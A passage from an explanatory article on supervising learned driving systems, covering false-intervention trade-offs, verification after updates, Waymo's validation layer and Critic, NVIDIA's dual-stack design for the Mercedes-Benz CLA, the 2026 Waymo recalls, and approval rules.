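| Never intervenes | 100 | 0 | 99.99% | 100,000 |
| The one in the example | 1 | 1,000 | 99.90% | 2,000 |
| Always intervenes | 0 | 999,900 | 0.01% | 999,900 |

A supervisor trained for the highest percentage of correct decisions would never intervene, while one penalised only for missed dangers would always intervene. The neural-network supervisor, with its 47 per cent false-intervention rate, was partway to the second extreme. Explicit penalties for both errors avoid the two extremes, but the result depends on the size of each penalty. If false interventions mean hard braking on a motorway, and one in ten causes a crash, then 1,000 of them cause 100 crashes and cancel out the benefit of catching 99 unsafe decisions.

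Luque-Cerpa and colleagues dealt with this by treating the two errors separately. During training, they recorded only whether each controller broke the rule, and the designers then set the limit at which the fail-safe takes over. Engineers can therefore adjust the balance without retraining, and can see how many false interventions come with each gain in safety. They still have to judge how bad each error is.

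### Verification after an update

Suppose engineers want to show with 95 per cent confidence that a supervisor misses less than 1 per cent of unsafe decisions. If they test it on *n* independent unsafe cases and it catches all of them, they need

0.99<sup>*n*</sup> < 0.05,

which gives *n* = 299. At 100 unsafe decisions per million, it takes about three million decisions of driving to collect that many. An update to the supervisor means repeating the test. An update to the driving program means collecting new cases too, because its mistakes will have changed. Simulation makes this cheaper, as long as the simulated mistakes resemble the real ones.

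Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026), in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, argue for limiting what an update can affect. Retraining a single large model for icy roads may change its behaviour on dry ones, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Their design, HYDRA, instead uses small models that each predict how the machine behaves under one set of conditions. Engineers freeze each model after validating it. A separate program selects or blends the models, and a monitor can switch to a fallback controller when no model fits.

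Engineers may add a model only if the existing ones are inadequate on data kept aside for testing. They then retest the monitor and the program that selects among the models, but they don't retrain the older models. This should reduce retesting, although the design is still a proposal without experiments. Spotorno and colleagues acknowledge that the small models may share sensors, training data and software tools, so one fault could affect several of them, and that frozen weights don't prove the parts are independent. The approach also requires that a manageable number of models can cover all the conditions the machine will meet, which seems more feasible for braking on different surfaces than for handling everything that might happen on a city street.

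### Who supervises the supervisor?

Adding another learned supervisor on top helps only with errors that the layers don't share. In the example, any further supervisor with the same blind spots would also miss the 29 shared dangers, and it would add false interventions of its own.

A person could review the interventions instead. But at ten decisions a second, the supervisor in the example would send its reviewer a false alarm every 100 seconds for each car. People become careless when ten out of eleven alarms are false, and a few dozen cars would create a backlog like the one Waymo's robotaxis experienced during the power cut.

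The more convincing answer is to end the chain with something simple enough to verify, such as the fallback controller in Simplex or RailCab's barrier between the optimiser and the actuators. This works for dangers that engineers can express as a limit on position, speed or distance, but not for the burning roof, because a verified landing controller would still land there. The learned supervisor may be the only layer able to recognise dangers of that kind, in which case no verified layer can catch its mistakes.

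### Comparing the remedies

Limiting the supervisor's authority has the best experimental support among these designs. AESOP's language model could only choose from prepared recoveries or let the flight continue, and this worked in simulation and on a real drone. In the running example, limited authority doesn't reduce the 30 missed dangers, but it can replace the 1,000 emergency stops with gentle slowing.

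A verified fallback underneath can reduce the number of missed dangers that cause harm. If 20 of the 30 would take the car out of a region that engineers can calculate, the fallback stops those 20 and leaves 10. The Simplex experiments tested this idea with a pendulum and a delivery robot, and Phan and colleagues showed in simulation that such a fallback can contain a network still learning. The tests of the contextual monitor are weaker evidence for this, because its fail-safe in the lane task relied on CARLA's built-in lane-following program, which the researchers treated as safe.

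The most direct way to reduce shared blind spots is to give the supervisor different training data and sensors from the system it watches. If this cuts the dangers that both miss from 29 to 15, about 16 unsafe decisions get through instead of 30. The overlap between their errors matters more than the supervisor's accuracy alone, but none of the experiments by Luque-Cerpa, Labiosa, Sinha and their respective colleagues measured it. The CLIP comparison does suggest that separate training helps.

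Freezing a supervisor's weights in service keeps its test results valid for longer and lets investigators reproduce a failure with the same model that caused it. Freezing doesn't help the supervisor catch more dangers, and the supervisor will keep making a known mistake until someone releases an update. Luque-Cerpa et al. and Sinha et al. tested supervisors that had finished training, but didn't compare them with versions that continued to learn.

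These experiments have not tested staged updates, in which a new version goes to a few vehicles first. The example suggests that staged updates would reveal a rise in false interventions much sooner than a rise in missed dangers. If 1 per cent of a fleet has the new supervisor, it checks 10,000 of every million decisions the fleet makes and should intervene falsely about 10 times. A jump to 100 would be obvious within a day or so of driving. But on average only one of those 10,000 decisions is unsafe. The fleet would have to make about 300 million decisions for the new supervisor to check 299 unsafe ones, so engineers would probably release the update to every vehicle long before they knew whether it missed more dangers than the old version.

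## Waymo and NVIDIA: checking a learned driver on public roads

Most learned supervisors in the research literature have run only in simulators. Waymo's robotaxis carry paying passengers in more than ten American cities. A trained model plans their driving, and a second onboard system checks its plans. In NVIDIA's design for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a trained model and a conventional driving program run side by side. Both companies describe these designs mainly in blog posts, product pages and speeches, which outline each mechanism but give few details.

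The cars differ in who is responsible for driving. Waymo's robotaxi operates at Level 4 of the industry's scale, so within its operational design domain the system does all the driving and must reach a safe stop by itself if it can't go on. The CLA is a Level 2 car, which can steer, brake and accelerate from one address to another, but the person at the wheel is still the driver and has to watch the road throughout. NVIDIA markets this as "Level 2++", which isn't a level on the scale. Ola Källenius, the head of Mercedes-Benz, called it "a very sophisticated level two system", according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026). He had driven one through San Francisco and into Silicon Valley for more than an hour without interruption. Such uneventful drives are a risk at Level 2 because the driver may stop paying attention,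 and the safety design depends on that attention. NVIDIA expected the system to be on US roads by the end of 2026.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's driving model. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects and a set of embeddings. A second part, a vision-language model trained with the help of Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, this part can prompt the car to turn around. A decoder uses the output of both parts to predict what other road users will do, draw a map, propose trajectories (paths with timings) for the car, and produce "signals for trajectory validation". The car runs small versions of these models, trained to reproduce the behaviour of much larger ones.

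A separate, AI-based validation layer then checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

Some of these checks are much easier than others. If a trajectory takes a bend of radius *r* at speed *v*, the tyres have to supply a sideways acceleration of

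*v*²/*r*.

A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) around a curve with a radius of 30 metres accelerates sideways at 7.5 metres per second squared, which good tyres might manage on a dry road but probably not on a wet one. Checking this requires only the trajectory and an estimate of grip. Checks for running red lights and for collisions also depend on perception and prediction, which are the hard parts of driving. The first requires detecting that the light is red, and the second requires predicting where everyone nearby will be a few seconds from now.

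Waymo calls the layer independent, but it has not said publicly whether the layer has its own sensors or builds its own picture of the road. The 2025 description suggests that the layer shares some information with the driving model. The decoder that proposes trajectories also supplies signals for validating them, and Waymo says the driving model's list of objects makes safety checks possible while the car drives. If the validation layer relies on that list, an error in it could make both the driving model and the layer fail, which is known as a common-cause failure.

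The layer is also at least partly learned. Waymo mentions reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI" among its techniques. A limit on sideways acceleration needs neither, so the learned parts presumably make harder judgements, such as how likely a collision is or how a traffic rule applies at an unusual junction. A fixed limit on collision risk gives little protection if a trained model underestimates that risk.

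Waymo has not disclosed what the car does after the layer rejects a trajectory. It could use the next-best trajectory, brake, or follow a stored path to a stop. The response matters on a freeway, where the car needs another plan within a fraction of a second. All of these responses are overrides, the lowest rung of the ladder of intervention. On the public evidence, the layer is a supervisor but not a reflective one, because Waymo has not described any way for it to retune the model, replace a component or narrow the operational design domain during a trip, or a self-model that would let it choose such a change.

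### NVIDIA's two stacks

In the CLA, an end-to-end model called Alpamayo does the core driving. It is a vision-language-action model, which processes images, reasons in words and produces driving actions. A classical stack, with separate programs for perception and planning, runs alongside it, and NVIDIA describes this stack as safety-certified. The arrangement resembles the decomposition that ISO 26262 allows.

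A third component, the "policy and safety evaluator", stands between the two stacks. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that the evaluator returns control to the simpler system when confidence in a situation is low, according to TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026).

This is close to Simplex, but the trigger is different. A Simplex decision module checks whether the fallback controller can still keep the car safe, however confident the main controller is. An evaluator that relies on confidence would leave a confident but mistaken model in control. It may also hand control to the classical stack at a bad moment. The model is most likely to be unsure in rare situations, but NVIDIA uses Alpamayo because it expects the model to supply the reasoning those situations require. The handover could still be safer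 if the classical stack slowed or stopped the car, but NVIDIA has not published how the stack responds.

RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) gives a second account of the selection, based on a demonstration by Sarah Tariq, who leads NVIDIA's driving software. In it, the car compares the paths from both stacks and takes the safest and most comfortable one, which is usually the learned model's. The two accounts could describe the same evaluator, since it may also score confidence. But if comfort counts in the same score as safety, the designers have to make sure that the car can't choose a more comfortable path over a safer one.

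RoboHorizon, a secondhand source, also reports that both stacks run on a single chip. If so, one hardware fault could stop both, and the driver would have to take over. NVIDIA describes redundancy in sensing, planning, execution and the vehicle's hardware, but this doesn't establish which faults would leave one of the CLA's two stacks running. This matters more at Level 4, which NVIDIA intends the same software platform to reach.

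The evaluator is higher on the ladder than Waymo's layer because it can switch between the two controllers, though it doesn't alter either one.

| | Waymo robotaxi | Mercedes-Benz CLA |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for driving | The automated system (Level 4) | The person at the wheel (Level 2) |
| What the layer assesses | Each trajectory's physical limits, legality and collision risk | Confidence in the situation, or the safety and comfort of two paths |
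| Known power | Block a trajectory | Choose the classical stack |
| Learned parts | The driving model and at least part of the validation layer | The end-to-end model; the evaluator is undisclosed |
| Other undisclosed points | The layer's inputs, the response after a veto, the rate of false interventions | How it measures confidence, when it switches back, the rate of false interventions |
| Highest rung described | Veto or override | Switch the controller |

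### The Critic and the release loop

Waymo's second way of correcting its driving model, the Critic, works away from the car and far more slowly. The Critic is a set of trained models that grade driving on qualities such as legality, safety and braking comfort. It reviews the millions of miles the fleet drives each week, along with tens of billions of simulated miles, and flags poor driving, which lets human engineers concentrate on the hardest cases.

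Waymo describes two loops around the Critic. In the inner loop, Waymo trains the driving model in simulation by reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises its actions. The outer loop starts when the Critic flags an event on real roads. Waymo then generates better ways of handling the event and adds them to the training data. Waymo tests the retrained model in simulation, the Critic checks whether the problem has gone, and the new version reaches the fleet only after a safety review. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) refers to twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before major changes, including safety-relevant software updates.

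These loops can change almost anything in the driving model, much more than the validation layer can. They also fit the MAPE-K pattern, with a software release as the last step. But the car runs a fixed version throughout each trip, so if it meets a badly marked roadworks entrance tonight, the Critic can't help it then, though it can help cars that pass a similar one next month.

One freeway recall gives a rough idea of the delay. Seven Waymo cars drove into construction zones near San Francisco on 18 May 2026. Waymo began installing corrected software on 16 June and had it on all its driverless cars by 29 June, six weeks after the incidents. In the meantime it restricted freeway driving. Such a restriction takes effect much faster than retraining, and it changes where the cars may go instead of how they drive. Colwell's research car similarly narrowed its own domain after a fault, but at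 Waymo people made the decision for the whole fleet.

Like a frozen supervisor, software that changes only between releases is easier to test and to investigate after a crash. A supervisor that changes the software during a trip can respond to one car's dirty lens or worn brakes within seconds, but it may produce an untested combination. A bad change made during a trip affects one car, at least at first, while a bad release puts the same mistake into thousands.

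Waymo recognises that without a good Critic, the driving model "risks 'grading its own homework'". But the company builds the driving model, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model. If that model misreads an unusual row of cones as the edge of an open lane, the driving model may enter the lane and the Critic may approve. Road workers, police and passengers would notice such a mistake, so their reports are a valuable outside check on the system.

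### What the recalls say about checking trajectories

Waymo filed several recalls with NHTSA in 2026. None of the filings or reports examined here attributes an event to the validation layer, so they don't establish that it failed. They do describe driving that none of the onboard safeguards prevented.

The first recall began with an incident on 20 April, when an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 driving systems and leaves the field for the cause blank.

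The car detected the hazard and slowed down but did not stop. The validation layer might have had no rule for water depth. It could then have passed a slow, straight path through the water, because such a path can stay within the speed limit, hit nobody and need little grip until the tyres lose contact with the road. Equally, the layer might have had such a rule but received too low an estimate of the depth, or it might have been what slowed the car down. The software might also have rated stopping on a fast road as more dangerous than continuing.

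Waymo's interim remedy, applied the same day, used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from places and weather in which they were likely to meet a flooded high-speed road. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall and asked for an amended report describing that remedy. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

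The construction-zone recall involved 13 events and 3,871 driving systems. In six events in Phoenix in April, cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. In the other seven, near San Francisco in May, cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) again leaves the cause field blank, but its defect description refers to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or did both.

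These problems would call for different improvements to a trajectory check. If the car doesn't recognise the closure, a path into the closed lane looks legal, and a check that uses the same picture of the road will accept it. Giving the check separate perception could help. If the car recognises the closure but gives another hazard priority, the check may have to choose between two paths that each break a rule. For example, staying in lane may appear to risk hitting a slow lorry, while moving over means entering the coned-off lane. Rejecting both leaves the car without a plan, so something has to rank the violations, and a wrong ranking can send the car among road workers.

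Waymo's new software addressed both problems by improving recognition of construction zones and changing the car's priorities. It also slowed the car when it might already be in a construction zone, which helps even when recognition is uncertain. Waymo also made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. But seven cars made the mistake on one day in May, so remote staff could face a backlog like the one during the San Francisco power cut.

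Freeway service resumed on 25 June. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* gives these dates, citing the department's spokesman. The DMV noted that the incidents happened after Waymo's corrections for similar ones in May. Waymo suspended freeway service in other states as well.

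Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an opinionated car site's summary of the filings, counts eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them and was still working on a remedy. Without knowing the number of freeway miles driven in each period, an outsider can't tell whether the June software made such incidents rarer.

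The other recall followed a collision on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic. According to AutoSpies, an officer signalled the car to stop and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that the officer was temporarily hidden and that Waymo finished installing an update on 6 November.

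A check of the new trajectory against the visible scene could have found nothing wrong. To reject it, the car would have had to remember that the officer's instruction still applied. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a similar sequence in an earlier recall, in which cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or withdrawn its stop arm. Cruise's robotaxi also stopped after hitting a pedestrian and then moved again. In all three cases the car needed a good reason to move again, and a clear path was not enough. In November 2026, NHTSA was investigating whether Waymo's school-bus update had worked, because most of the violations had occurred after the company reported installing it.

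### What crash statistics can establish

Waymo's strongest safety evidence comes from the fleet as a whole. After more than 100 million driverless miles, Waymo claimed that its cars had over ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. The fleet had passed 200 million miles by August 2026. A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data, reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that the crash rate per mile was falling, although the number of accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as more cars went into service.

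These figures matter more to a passenger than any description of the software, but they don't isolate the supervisor's contribution. If the driving model proposes *r* dangerous trajectories per million miles and the validation layer misses a share *m* of them, then

*rm*

dangerous trajectories per million miles get through. Ten proposals with a 10 per cent miss rate leave one. So does a model that makes one dangerous proposal and has a validation layer that catches nothing. The sensors, the maps, remote staff and Waymo's choice of roads affect the result too.

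To estimate how much the layer contributes, researchers would need the trajectories it rejected and a simulation of the car following them. The simulation would also show when the layer intervened unnecessarily. Waymo has a simulator suited to this but has not published such a comparison in its accounts of the layer. Fleet averages can also hide specific weaknesses. Closed freeway lanes make up a tiny part of 200 million miles, so a car can have an excellent overall record and still endanger people working in those lanes.

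There is less evidence for NVIDIA's evaluator. The CLA has a five-star Euro NCAP rating, to which its collision-avoidance features contributed, but the rating doesn't measure how well the evaluator chooses between stacks. Huang also claimed safety certification for "every single line of code", the chip and the system. Certification can provide evidence about how engineers developed a component and handled its faults, but it can't establish that a learned model will interpret every street correctly. Future crash figures for the CLA will also need careful reading, because they will omit cases in which both stacks made a mistake and an alert driver braked in time.

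### Approval and software changes

The rules for such systems depend heavily on where the car drives. Under US federal law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles without needing a regulator to approve the design before sale, and they must recall vehicles if a safety defect appears. California also requires permits for driverless cars, which gave its DMV the power to keep Waymo off freeways. Europe, Japan and many other countries use type approval, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale.

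The UN regulation on automated driving systems, which regulators scheduled for adoption in June 2026, belongs to this second tradition. It requires a safety management system that auditors can inspect and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. While driving, the system must detect faults and the limits of its operational design domain, and respond safely when it can't continue. The manufacturer must also monitor vehicles in service and report serious events. The regulation doesn't prescribe a separate validation layer or a second stack, so designs like Waymo's and NVIDIA's would both need evidence of their safety to be approved.

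A manufacturer can change software after type approval, but it must notify the authority if the change affects what the authority approved. The authority then decides whether the existing approval can cover the new version or whether more tests are needed. UN Regulation No. 156 also requires a managed process for updates, including records of which software is on which vehicle. The CLA's Level 2 functions fall under other rules, including UN Regulation No. 171, which leaves responsibility with the driver and requires the car to monitor whether the driver is paying attention.

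Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization give more engineering detail, though neither is law by itself. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on designing and testing Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, including how they behave when something fails and how they are monitored after release. Under ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, engineers must maintain the safety argument for a trained model while it is in service, using field data to check whether the argument's assumptions still hold. A retrained model therefore needs new evidence, even if its code is unchanged.

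Waymo's release loop suits advance review, because each release is a fixed version that an authority could examine. A supervisor that keeps learning on the road would be harder to approve, since two cars that left the factory identical could have different rules a month later. Its makers would probably have to seek approval for limits on what it can learn and change. Advance review would also delay ordinary updates. It might have exposed weaknesses in Waymo's June software before November, but it would also have kept the older software in use for longer or kept the cars off the freeway.
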